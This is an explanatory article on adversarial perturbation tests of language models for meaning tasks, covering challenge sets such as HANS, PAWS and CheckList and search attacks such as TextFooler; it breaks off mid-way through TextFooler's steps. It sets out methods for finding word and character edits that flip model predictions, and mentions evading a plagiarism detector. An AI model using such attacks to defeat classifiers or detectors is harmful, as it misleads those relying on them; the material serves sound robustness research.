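# Adversarial perturbations for testing language models on tasks about meaning

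## What an adversarial test of a language model checks

An adversarial test alters the text of inputs that a language model answers correctly, keeps track of the correct answers, and records which altered inputs the model gets wrong. Each alteration is called a perturbation, and an altered input that the model gets wrong is called an adversarial example. An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples for a given model.

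Researchers use adversarial tests because ordinary test scores may overstate a model's ability. A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so surface cues that predict the answers in one tend to predict them in the other. A model that relies on such a cue, called a shortcut, can score well without the ability the task is supposed to measure. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) made this argument when the best system on a popular reading test had reached 84.7%, compared with 91.2% for people. Jia and Liang doubted that the system understood much of the test material. Jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to extract forbidden output from a model, have a different goal and are a separate subject.

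### Five tasks about meaning

In natural language inference, also known as textual entailment, the input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open (labelled "neutral"). Entailment here is looser than in logic. A premise entails a hypothesis if someone who reads the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected the SNLI corpus of about 570,000 such pairs by showing crowdworkers the caption of a photo without the photo. The caption "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

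The contradiction label depends on a convention about whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if they do. To settle this, Bowman and colleagues tied both sentences of every pair to one scene, but annotators still disagreed on some pairs. In a check of some 57,000 pairs, all five annotators agreed on 58%, and about 2% had no majority label. An adversarial test on such data has the same limitation, since a wrong answer counts against a model only where readers agree on the right one.

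Paraphrase identification is the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "Flights to Florida from NYC", but "Flights from Florida to New York" means something different even though it has exactly the same words as the first sentence. The example comes from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a collection of sentence pairs with high word overlap.

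Sentiment analysis labels an opinion positive or negative. "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" is a negative review, and a model has to label it negative even though it recommends buying something. In reading comprehension, the input is a passage and a question about it. In the version that *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) made standard, the answer is always a segment of the passage. Given a paragraph in which Nikola Tesla's uncles pay for him to leave Gospić for Prague in January 1880, the answer to "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" is "Prague".

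Sentence similarity differs from the other four tasks because its answer is a number. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) uses a scale from 0 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (equivalence). "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" rate a 5. "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" rate a 2. A tester attacking a similarity model therefore has to decide first how far a score must move to count as wrong.

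### What the model receives, and how it answers

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, a vector called its word embedding, and computes with those vectors. Training tends to give nearby vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) attacked models that used 300 numbers per word.

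An edit that a reader barely notices can therefore give the model a different token sequence. *perturber* (October 2026), a paper on a software library for such edits, gives a few examples. A doubled space lengthens the token sequence, while swapping two easily confused words can leave the token count unchanged. Both kinds of edit flipped answers, even though a second language model had rated every pair as equivalent in meaning. The examples were selected from an unfinished study, so they show that such flips happen but not how often.

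Researchers run these tests on two kinds of model. A fine-tuned classifier starts from a pretrained model, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and developers train it further on labelled examples of one task. Its last layer gives each label a probability, and the label with the highest probability is the answer. Most of the founding results on adversarial text concern classifiers of this kind or the smaller networks that came before them. An instructed model, the kind behind today's chat assistants, receives the task as a prompt and generates its answer as text, which the tester must map onto a label. The text may not be one of the labels, and the wording of the prompt can also affect the result. Benchmarks used for classifiers can also be used for instructed models. For example, *Lost in Inference* (2024) went back to SNLI and related benchmarks to evaluate large language models.

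### The formal definition

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, define a successful attack by a goal and a list of constraints. Let $f$ be the model and $x$ an input whose correct answer $y$ the model gives, so that $f(x)=y$. Each constraint $C_i(x,x')$ is a yes-or-no condition on the altered text $x'$. Together the constraints fix the allowed set

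$$S(x)=\{x' : C_1(x,x'),\dots,C_n(x,x') \text{ all hold}\}.$$

An adversarial example is then an $x'$ in $S(x)$ with $f(x')\neq y'$, where $y'$ is the correct answer to $x'$. For edits that should not change the correct answer, $y'=y$, and the goal is simply to make the model change its answer. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the documentation of the open-source attack library TextAttack, explains that the library's attacks enforce the condition $f(x)=y$ by skipping any input that the model already gets wrong.

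In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues gave their network, a small one by later standards, the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line". It answered "entailment" with 86% confidence. When they changed "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis, it answered "contradiction" with 43% confidence. In this test, $S(x)$ contained hypotheses with a limited share of words replaced by near-synonyms, and $y'$ was still "entailment".

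An attack's success rate can be interpreted only alongside the constraints that define $S(x)$, because looser constraints allow more perturbations that might succeed. Morris and colleagues sort the usual constraints into four families and illustrate them on Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Writing "winter's day" breaks the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar. A heavily misspelled version breaks a limit on the number of changed characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" satisfies the constraints on meaning and grammar, but a reader may suspect that someone has altered the line, which the fourth kind of constraint is meant to prevent. Which constraints apply depends on the purpose of the attack. A student trying to get a plagiarised paper past a detector needs grammatical sentences, while a tester who studies typos does not. Even a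 perturbation that keeps the meaning can change the correct label. For example, if the task is to tell Early Modern English from Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the label.

### Why the image method does not carry over

Researchers first found adversarial examples in image classifiers, and the method there is simple. An image is a grid of numbers. The model's loss, a measure of its error, varies smoothly with each of them, so the attacker can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to every pixel raises the loss fastest, and take a small step that way. The viewer sees the same picture and the label cannot have changed. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) writes the problem as

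$$\min_{x'} \|x-x'\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x)=l,\; f(x')=l',\; l\neq l',$$

that is, find the smallest change that moves the model from one label to another. For images both the distance and the search are routine calculations. For sentences it is unclear what the distance should be, and there is no gradient with respect to a word, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad".

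Word embeddings are numbers, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them, but a vector moved slightly away from that of "good" usually corresponds to no word. Alzantot and colleagues add that if the attacker replaces every word with a neighbour in embedding space, the result reads badly, and any reader will notice.

A more serious problem is that a small change to a text can change the correct answer, whereas a small change in pixel values guarantees that an image's correct label stays the same. "Install" and "uninstall" differ by two letters, yet a complete rewrite of a sentence may preserve all the meaning that matters. The tester therefore has to establish the correct answer for each altered text separately, which an image attacker rarely needs to do.

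The search is also hard. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, put the number of candidate texts at $K^T$ for a vocabulary of $K$ tokens and a text of $T$ positions. With 30,000 tokens and a ten-token text, that is about $6\times10^{44}$, far too many to try, so practical attacks rely on heuristics or approximations.

How well an attack works depends partly on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, and can use the gradients to choose promising replacements, although they do not identify a word directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs, but papers differ on which outputs the term allows. In Alzantot and colleagues' attack, the attacker saw the confidence score for every label and could tell whether an edit had brought the model closer to an error.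 Li and colleagues call that case "grey-box" and reserve "black-box" for an attacker who sees only the final answer.

### Three kinds of accuracy

"Does the model generalise?" can mean at least three things, and they have different answers. Write $D$ for the distribution that the training data came from and $D'$ for some other one:

$$A_{\text{same}}=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x)=y], \qquad A_{\text{other}}=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D'}[f(x)=y],$$

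$$A_{\text{worst}}=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x')=y' \text{ for every } x'\in S(x)].$$

An ordinary test set estimates $A_{\text{same}}$. $A_{\text{other}}$ is accuracy on out-of-distribution data. For example, the later corpus MNLI is out-of-distribution for a model trained on SNLI, because SNLI's premises are all photo captions, while MNLI's come from a range of written and spoken English. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) scored models on MNLI twice in *GLUE*, a benchmark of nine language tasks, once on the genres the models had trained on and once on new ones.

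An adversarial test tries to estimate $A_{\text{worst}}$, which cannot exceed $A_{\text{same}}$ if $S(x)$ includes the unchanged text. A tester cannot measure $A_{\text{worst}}$ directly, because an attack tries only some members of $S(x)$. If an attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor. The reported accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on $A_{\text{worst}}$, as long as the recorded answers are right.

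A model can do very well on ordinary test examples and badly on harder ones, even if nobody has searched for its weak points. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on pairs of questions from the website Quora, where it scored over 90%. It scored 33% on PAWS, their set of Quora pairs that share most of their words. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so a rule that answered "paraphrase" every time would have done almost as well. This suggests that the 2019 model had learned to count shared words. PAWS is a challenge set, a fixed collection built around one suspected weakness. Unlike an attack, it was not adapted to the errors of the model being tested.

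Success on one measure of robustness is weak evidence of success on another. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) cites work on images in which robustness to artificial changes brought little or no robustness to natural ones, and describes the connection for text as underexplored. Li and colleagues report that a method that helps on one kind of unfamiliar data sometimes hurts on another. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) reviewed 449 papers and found no consensus on which kind matters. Instructed models make testing harder still, because their training data is vast and mostly undisclosed, so a tester often cannot tell whether a given test set lies inside $D$ or outside it.

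### Oversensitivity and overstability

For the premise "A man plays a guitar on a crowded street" and the hypothesis "A man plays an instrument", the correct label is entailment. Changing "crowded" to "busy" in the premise should not change the label, because the street has no bearing on whether the man plays an instrument. A model that switches to "neutral" or "contradiction" is oversensitive, meaning that it changes its answer although the meaning relevant to the task has not changed.

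The tester can then restore the original premise and change "an instrument" to "a violin" in the hypothesis. A man with a guitar is no evidence of a man with a violin, so "entailment" is now wrong. A model that still gives that answer is overstable, meaning that its answer stays the same when the relevant meaning changes. As with the sinking boats, the correct new label depends on whether both sentences describe the same scene. If they describe one man in one scene, as in SNLI, "contradiction" is the natural choice, and if they may describe different men, "neutral" is. A careful tester either specifies the convention or counts only "entailment" as an error.

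The phrase "relevant to the task" is important in both definitions because the swap from guitar to violin would not matter for a sentiment classifier but would matter a good deal for a paraphrase model.

Jia and Liang drew this contrast in 2017 to distinguish their attack, which adds a distracting sentence to a passage, from the image attacks, which exploit oversensitivity. One model can have both weaknesses. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) tested a recurrent network on technical-support chats and scored its replies by how well their technical verbs matched those in the original human reply. On unaltered chats it scored 5.94 out of 100. When they paraphrased the user's messages, which should have made no difference, the score fell to 4.25, though a neural network wrote the paraphrases and some may have changed the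 meaning. When they negated the main verb, which should have produced a different reply, the score barely changed, at 6.06.

Testing for only one weakness can mislead. A program that answered "entailment" to everything would pass every test for oversensitivity that started from an entailment pair. Niu and Bansal found a milder case of this in DynoNet, a system in which two agents chat to find the one entry their databases share. None of the edits that had worked on the support chats hurt its performance, and they concluded from further tests that it ignored everything in the messages except the names of the entries' contents.

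## Writing test pairs by rule and by hand

Before writing a perturbation, a tester decides how it should affect the correct answer. The edit may leave the answer unchanged, move it in a known direction or replace it. This choice determines whether the test can detect oversensitivity or overstability.

Researchers built the best-known sets of such edits between 2018 and 2021 and tested models from those years on them, so the scores do not show whether the sets still distinguish between models in 2026.

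### CheckList's three types of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method built around this decision using ideas from software testing. The tester draws a grid. Each row is an ability the task needs, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and each column is one of three types of test. The paper illustrated all three types on Google's commercial sentiment model as of November 2019.

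A minimum functionality test is a set of short, simple examples with known labels that test one behaviour. The tester writes them from scratch, often by filling the slots of a template. A template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing yields "I didn't love the food" and many similar sentences, all labelled negative. Google's model got 76.4% of them wrong.

An invariance test changes an existing text in a way that should not affect the answer. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change the sentiment. But swapping place names changed the model's answer in 20.8% of cases, even though Ribeiro and colleagues ignored probability shifts of 0.1 or less.

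A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should push the answer in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline, the sentiment should not become more positive. With negative phrases like this one, the model's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. This type of test also covers edits that should change the answer entirely. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicate questions, but changing "England" to "Turkey" in one of them means they are no longer duplicates.

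Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same model, so testers can run them on unlabelled text. However, a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice.

Tests like these can expose failures that an ordinary test set misses. After training on movie reviews, BERT correctly labelled 91.5% of the validation sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of templated sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". BERT made no errors on short sentences about flights with a plainly positive or negative adjective, so the change of topic from films to flights does not explain these failures. Other failure rates in the same study are less informative. For example, BERT got 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian" wrong, but its training data had only positive and negative labels.

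### When a substitution preserves truth

Many tests replace a word with a more general or more specific one, and the effect on the answer depends on the rest of the sentence. "A dog barked" entails "An animal barked". "No dog barked" does not entail "No animal barked", because a fox may have barked. Let $D$ be the set of dogs, $A$ the set of animals and $B$ the set of things that barked. Every dog is an animal, so $D\subseteq A$, and therefore

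$$D\cap B\neq\varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; A\cap B\neq\varnothing, \qquad\text{but}\qquad D\cap B=\varnothing \;\not\Rightarrow\; A\cap B=\varnothing.$$

With "no", the inference runs the other way, and "No animal barked" entails "No dog barked".

A position in a sentence is upward entailing if replacing the word there with a more general one preserves truth, and downward entailing if replacing it with a more specific one does. One sentence can contain both. "Every dog barked" entails "Every poodle barked", with a more specific noun, and "Every dog made a noise", with a more general verb. *HELP* (2019), a paper on a dataset of such inferences, explains that a negation reverses the direction of whatever it applies to. Some positions allow neither substitution. "Exactly one dog barked" does not entail "Exactly one animal barked", nor does the second entail the first.

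A program that generates test pairs therefore has to work out the direction of each position before it can assign a label. The program in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (2019) stores orderings such as poodle, dog, mammal, animal, and marks the direction of every word in a sentence. It replaces a word in the permitted direction to produce an entailment, or in the opposite direction to produce a neutral pair. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) uses a simpler design with sentences from SNLI, the corpus of photo captions. The replaced noun stands under "not" in 1,202 pairs, and no such operator affects it in another 1,476. A model that ignores "not" will do badly on the first group and well on the second.

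In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019), every model trained on SNLI and MNLI did worse on downward inferences than on upward ones.

Whether one word can replace another depends on the word's sense as well as its position. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, points out that "financial institute" can replace "bank" where someone deposits money but not where someone ties up a boat. "My chihuahua is sick" implies "My dog is sick", but a person who dislikes chihuahuas may like dogs in general. A rule that looks up replacements in a dictionary will therefore assign some wrong labels, so people checked at least a sample of most sets built this way.

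### Changing a word or adding a phrase

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, tested whether models could make inferences that depend on the meanings of common words. They took a premise from the SNLI training set and replaced one word, or occasionally a short noun phrase, to make the hypothesis. They used synonyms and more general words to produce entailments, and antonyms and mutually exclusive terms to produce contradictions, for example by replacing "saxophone" with "electric guitar". All replacement words occurred in the training data, so unseen words could not explain the models' errors.

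Some replacements make nonsense, such as changing "Michael Jordan" to "Michael Syria". To remove these, Glockner and colleagues discarded sentences in which the new word formed a two-word phrase that occurs fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. They then had three crowdworkers judge each remaining sentence pair, and rejected a pair if even one worker complained about its grammar. The final set has 8,193 pairs. Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy on it at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set.

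Models did much worse on the new pairs. ESIM, a recurrent network with attention, fell from 87.9% on SNLI to 65.6%. A similar network with access to WordNet, a database of word relations, fell only from 88.6% to 83.5%, which suggests that the other models lacked information about how words are related. Accuracy also varied with the training data. ESIM answered 98.5% of pairs correctly if the two swapped words had appeared in at least 100 contradictions during training, and 40.2% if they had appeared in none. It scored 96.1% on pairs that swapped colours and 3.3% on pairs that swapped planets.

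The overall scores can be misleading because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any model in the study. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues warn against using the set as a main test. The results by word category are more informative.

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sorted the best sentence encoder's mistakes on MNLI into groups and wrote a rule to reproduce each main type of mistake. The largest group, 29% of the mistakes, involved misleading word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and another 26% had no visible cause. The table lists the resulting tests with the range of accuracies for six models from 2017 and 2018. Random guessing would score about 33%.

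| Test | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (MNLI, familiar genres) | | 63.5–74.2% |
| Antonymy | one word replaced by its antonym | 6.3–36.4% |
| Numbers | a quantity altered, or "more than" or "less than" added | 21.2–31.3% |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 47.2–58.3% |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 39.5–52.4% |
| Length | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 48.0–63.7% |
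| Spelling | one word of the hypothesis misspelled | 51.1–68.3% |

The added phrases are always true, so they add no information. A premise $p$ is logically equivalent to "$p$ and true is true", and its relation to the hypothesis stays the same. On samples from the antonymy, numbers, overlap and length tests, human judgements matched the assigned label for between 85% and 91% of pairs.

The negation test shows how a test's name can mislead. Naik and colleagues expected "not" to push models towards "contradiction", but the models gave more wrong "neutral" answers, not more wrong "contradiction" answers. The overlap test serves as a rough control because its added phrase has no "not". Each model scored only 3 to 10 points higher on the overlap test, so most of the drop on the negation test seems to come from adding irrelevant words of any kind.

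### Same words, different structure

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models judge entailment by shared words. They defined three faulty rules that a model might have learned and built a challenge set, HANS, on which each rule gives wrong answers:

- Under the lexical overlap rule, a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. It wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor" after "The doctor was paid by the actor".
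- Under the subsequence rule, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. It wrongly accepts "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced".
- Under the constituent rule, a premise entails every complete phrase in its grammatical structure. It wrongly accepts "The artist slept" after "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

Training on MNLI does little to steer models away from these rules. Its training set contains 2,158 examples that fit the overlap rule and 261 that go against it. McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote ten templates per rule, five where the rule works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. They also merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", because either label was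 defensible for many pairs.

Four models from 2019 or earlier were almost always right when the answer was entailment, but when it was non-entailment, most scores were below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT had scored 84.1% on MNLI, but it failed on every pair that swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It did better on some other patterns, scoring 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". An average over the whole set hides the gap between entailment and non-entailment, because a program that always answered "entailment" would score 50%.

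HANS is also hard for people. Crowdworkers scored 76% and three linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so they were probably not following the faulty rules.

PAWS, the set of paraphrase pairs on which BERT scored 33%, applies the same idea to real text. Zhang and colleagues generated the pairs in two ways because one method alone would have made the label easy to guess. In the first, a program tags each word of a sentence with its grammatical role and refills the slots with the sentence's own words. "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" A language model scores the result, and the program keeps the new sentence $s'$ only if it is nearly as natural as the original $s$:

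$$\log P(s') \ge \log P(s) - 3.$$

Only about 3% of candidates passed this and the other filters. Most of these swaps change the meaning, so the second method translates sentences into German and back, which usually preserves it. Five people rated each pair, and Zhang and colleagues used only pairs on which at least four agreed. This removed pairs such as "Why is the 20th-century music so different from the 21st music?" and the same question with the centuries swapped, on which the raters split three to two.

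PAWS separated models only after they had trained on some of its pairs. Six models trained on ordinary question pairs from Quora all scored between 29% and 39%. After also training on about 12,000 PAWS pairs, BERT reached 85.0%, while a model that ignored word order reached only 30.0%. This suggests that the other models had learned to use word order. Small gaps between models still mean little, because the Quora part of PAWS has only 677 test pairs. At 85% accuracy, sampling error alone can produce a gap of almost four points between two equally good models.

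Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, put the words of MNLI examples in random order. Models largely gave the same labels as before, which is evidence that they made little use of word order. For 98.7% of the examples, at least one shuffled version still received the correct label of the original. This is weaker evidence, because random guessing among three labels would succeed at least once in ten shuffles for $1-(2/3)^{10}$, or 98.3%, of examples.

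Shuffling also leaves no clear correct answer, since a jumbled sentence may mean nothing. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) made "invalid" the correct answer for shuffled text and trained models to give it. This made BERT-based models more sensitive to word order.

### Edits by experts and annotators

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that the people who built a dataset also edit its test examples by hand. The builders first list the abilities the dataset is supposed to measure. They then take an example, called the pivot, and make small edits that usually change its label. In one movie review, "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" becomes "creates a deep connection", and with a few similar edits the review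 turns from negative to positive. The edited versions of the pivot form its contrast set.

A model passes a contrast set only if it answers every example in the set correctly. For $N$ pivots $x_i$ with contrast sets $C(x_i)$, its consistency is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y' \text{ for every } (x',y')\in C(x_i)\big].$$

Consistency is stricter than accuracy and depends on the size of the sets. A model that has a 90% chance of getting each example right, independently of the others, passes 90% of sets with one example but only 66% of sets with four. Comparing consistency between datasets is therefore fair only if their contrast sets are similar in size.

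Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, including one that pairs text with images. Models from 2020 scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. A contrast set can reveal that a model draws the line between labels in the wrong place, but even a high score cannot establish that the line is right everywhere, because experts cannot write every possible edit.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) used similar edits, mainly to produce training data. An annotator receives a text, its label and a different target label, and revises the text to fit the new label while changing as little as possible. For inference, the annotator changes only one of the two sentences. For example, the premise "A man plays a guitar on a crowded street" entails the hypothesis "A man plays an instrument". The annotator could change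 the premise to "A man sleeps on a crowded street" for the label "contradiction", or to "A man performs on a crowded street" for "neutral", since he may be juggling instead. The training data contains about 1,670 original pairs, each with two revised premises and two revised hypotheses.

The revised pairs also work as a test. A 2019 model trained on 500,000 original pairs scored 90.4% on original test pairs, 74.3% on pairs with a revised hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with a revised premise. Revising the premise probably lowers the score more because it leaves the same hypothesis with several different labels. In SNLI, models can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone, and a network given only the hypothesis got 69% right.

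### Writing examples against a model

For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote inference examples to make a particular model fail, and they explained their examples. After each round, the researchers set aside a new test set and trained a new model, which the writers targeted in the next round. There were three rounds, each harder than the one before. One purpose was to make the benchmark last longer, since the procedure can continue as models improve.

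Gardner and colleagues object that writers who collect data this way look for the particular weaknesses of the model in the loop, so the data may provide little information about the task as a whole. Comparisons between models also become unfair, because the target model is at a disadvantage against any model with different weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues would let writers try a handful of early edits on a model to find out which phenomena deserve attention, but not look at its answers while writing the actual test.

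The stress tests offer some evidence for the objection. Naik and colleagues chose their categories from the errors of a single model. Of the six models tested, it scored best on MNLI but worst on the numbers, overlap, negation and spelling tests. The choice of categories may have put it at a disadvantage, although Naik and colleagues attribute its trouble with spelling to its reliance on whole-word embeddings.

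However, models trained on Adversarial NLI set new records on several other inference benchmarks at the time, which suggests that the examples captured more than the quirks of the models they were written to fool. Replacing the target model after each round also spreads the examples over more than one model's weaknesses, though they still depend on the models chosen. A low score on such data does not show which ability a model lacks, so Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled all three development sets by hand with the types of inference each example requires. Testers can then score each type separately.

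### Cost, coverage and naturalness

Templates are the easiest way to produce many examples. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours each to find faults in a BERT model for duplicate questions. Those who worked without help wrote 5.8 tests on average, with about 7 examples per test, and found 2.2 faults that they rated as worth fixing. A second group, given CheckList's list of abilities and its templates, wrote 13.5 tests with 198 examples each and found 6.2 such faults. A third group had the list but no templates and found 5.5, so most of the gain in faults seems to come from the list. With six people per group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 is too small to interpret.

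Expert editing takes more work per example. Gardner and colleagues estimate about a person-week for 1,000 examples, though this varies widely between datasets. Crowd labour does not necessarily take fewer hours. The PAWS raters needed about 24 seconds per judgement, so five judgements on each of 1,000 pairs take about 33 hours, not counting the time spent correcting the sentences first. Crowdworkers are easier to recruit than experts, but Gardner and colleagues doubt that people who did not design a dataset can easily learn which distinctions it is meant to test.

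Templates cover rare constructions better than expert edits do. A tester who wanted to study the overlap rule with existing data would have found only 261 counterexamples in MNLI's training set, and about half of them contained a negation that revealed the answer. But a template covers only what its author thought of. Expert edits start from real examples, so they have the same variety as those examples and the same gaps in topics.

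Gardner and colleagues considered edits that change the label very hard to automate, because the program would already need to be able to do the task. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (2020) partly answers this with a program that makes contrast sets by applying known grammatical changes to SNLI and MNLI sentences. BERT and its successor RoBERTa failed on some of the simple changes. The method works only for changes whose effect on the label is known in advance.

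Editing a text word by word produces the narrowest range of test pairs. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, note that such edits can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice" but never into "an enjoyable thriller". They propose testing models against linguistic rules instead, where a rule may add, remove or replace any words as long as the task still makes sense. A model with performance $p$ on the original task passes for a given rule when its average performance on the texts that the rule generates is at least $p-\tau$, for a small tolerance $\tau$. They concede that programs still struggle to apply even basic rules such as negating a sentence, and they used templates for their own tests.

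Templates and automatic additions tend to produce unnatural text. Few people would write "The lawyer by the actor ran", a sentence from HANS, or end a remark with "and true is true". If a model fails on such text, the tester cannot be sure that it would fail on the same construction in ordinary prose. Expert edits of real reviews and news sentences largely avoid this problem, and PAWS reduces it by filtering candidates with a language model and having people correct those that remain.

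These sets have been public for years, so a model from 2026 may have seen HANS itself, or text much like it, during training. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data, most of their models went from near zero to high scores on the difficult half of HANS. A current model's high score could therefore reflect familiarity with the templates. A tester can check for this by writing new templates with different vocabulary and constructions and comparing the two results.

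## Searching for word and character changes that flip a prediction

A search attack makes new examples for each model, whereas a challenge set gives every model the same ones. In a search attack, a program edits an input, reads the model's output and uses it to choose the next edit. The results below come from models from 2017 to 2021, so they do not show how often the same attacks succeed on current models. Most of these attacks need the probability the model assigns to each label, which may not be available from an instructed model.

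### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, the paper that introduced the attack library of that name, build every attack from four parts:

- The goal determines whether an altered text counts as a success. It also gives each failed text a score for how close it came, usually the probability of the correct label. Any wrong label may count, or only a particular one.
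- The transformations are the edits that the attack may try, such as swapping a word for an entry in a thesaurus or deleting a letter.
- The constraints rule out some of the resulting texts, for example those with more than 20% of the words changed.
- The search method decides which of the remaining texts to send to the model and which edits to keep.

The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the same division. An attack's goal can also be to keep the answer the same. Input reduction, one of the library's 16 attacks, deletes as many words as it can without changing the model's label, so it tests for overstability. The attacks described below all test for oversensitivity.

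Half of the 16 attacks share one search method, and six take their replacement words from the same set of embeddings. A new attack often changes only one or two of an old attack's four parts, but its success rate depends on all four. Morris and colleagues ran a genetic attack with stricter limits on fluency than the original, and it succeeded on 73% of the film reviews they tried, compared with the 97% its inventors reported. They also attacked a different network, so the stricter limits may not explain the whole gap.

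### Why the attacker has to search

Suppose a text has ten words and each word has five acceptable substitutes. Every position then has six options, including the original word, so there are $6^{10}=60{,}466{,}176$ possible texts. At 100 queries a second, trying them all would take a week.

For a ten-word text with five substitutes per word, a greedy search needs about 60 queries. It uses ten to find which words affect the prediction most, by removing each word once. It then goes through the words, starting with the most influential, tries the five substitutes for each, and keeps the best one before moving on. That takes at most 50 more queries, and fewer if the label flips early. For $n$ words with $k$ substitutes each, the search needs about $n+nk$ queries, while there are $(k+1)^n$ possible texts.

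The attacker can also skip the ranking and try every substitute in every position before each change, which takes up to $50+45+\dots+5=275$ queries in the example. Beam search keeps several partly edited texts at each step instead of one, and keeping eight raises the maximum to 1,850 queries. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) confirmed in experiments that the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text for search with ranking, and with the square of the length for beam search and for greedy search without ranking.

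The search that uses fewer queries misses some adversarial examples because it never revises a choice. Two edits may flip the label together even if neither looks promising alone. In the same experiments, with unlimited queries, searches that ranked the words first achieved over 60% of the success rate of more thorough searches.

### TextFooler step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a four-step black-box attack that uses the ranked greedy search.

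1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the probability of the correct label $Y$ for the text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ the text without the word $w$. The importance of $w$ is

$$I_w=F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{\setminus w}).$$

If the deletion alone changes the model's label to some $\bar Y$, the program adds the rise in the probability of $\bar Y$. It then removes words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

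2. **Find substitutes.** For the most important word, the program takes up to 50 of its nearest neighbours among word embeddings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.) Ordinary embeddings often put "good" near "bad", since the two words occur in similar contexts. TextFooler therefore uses embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together.

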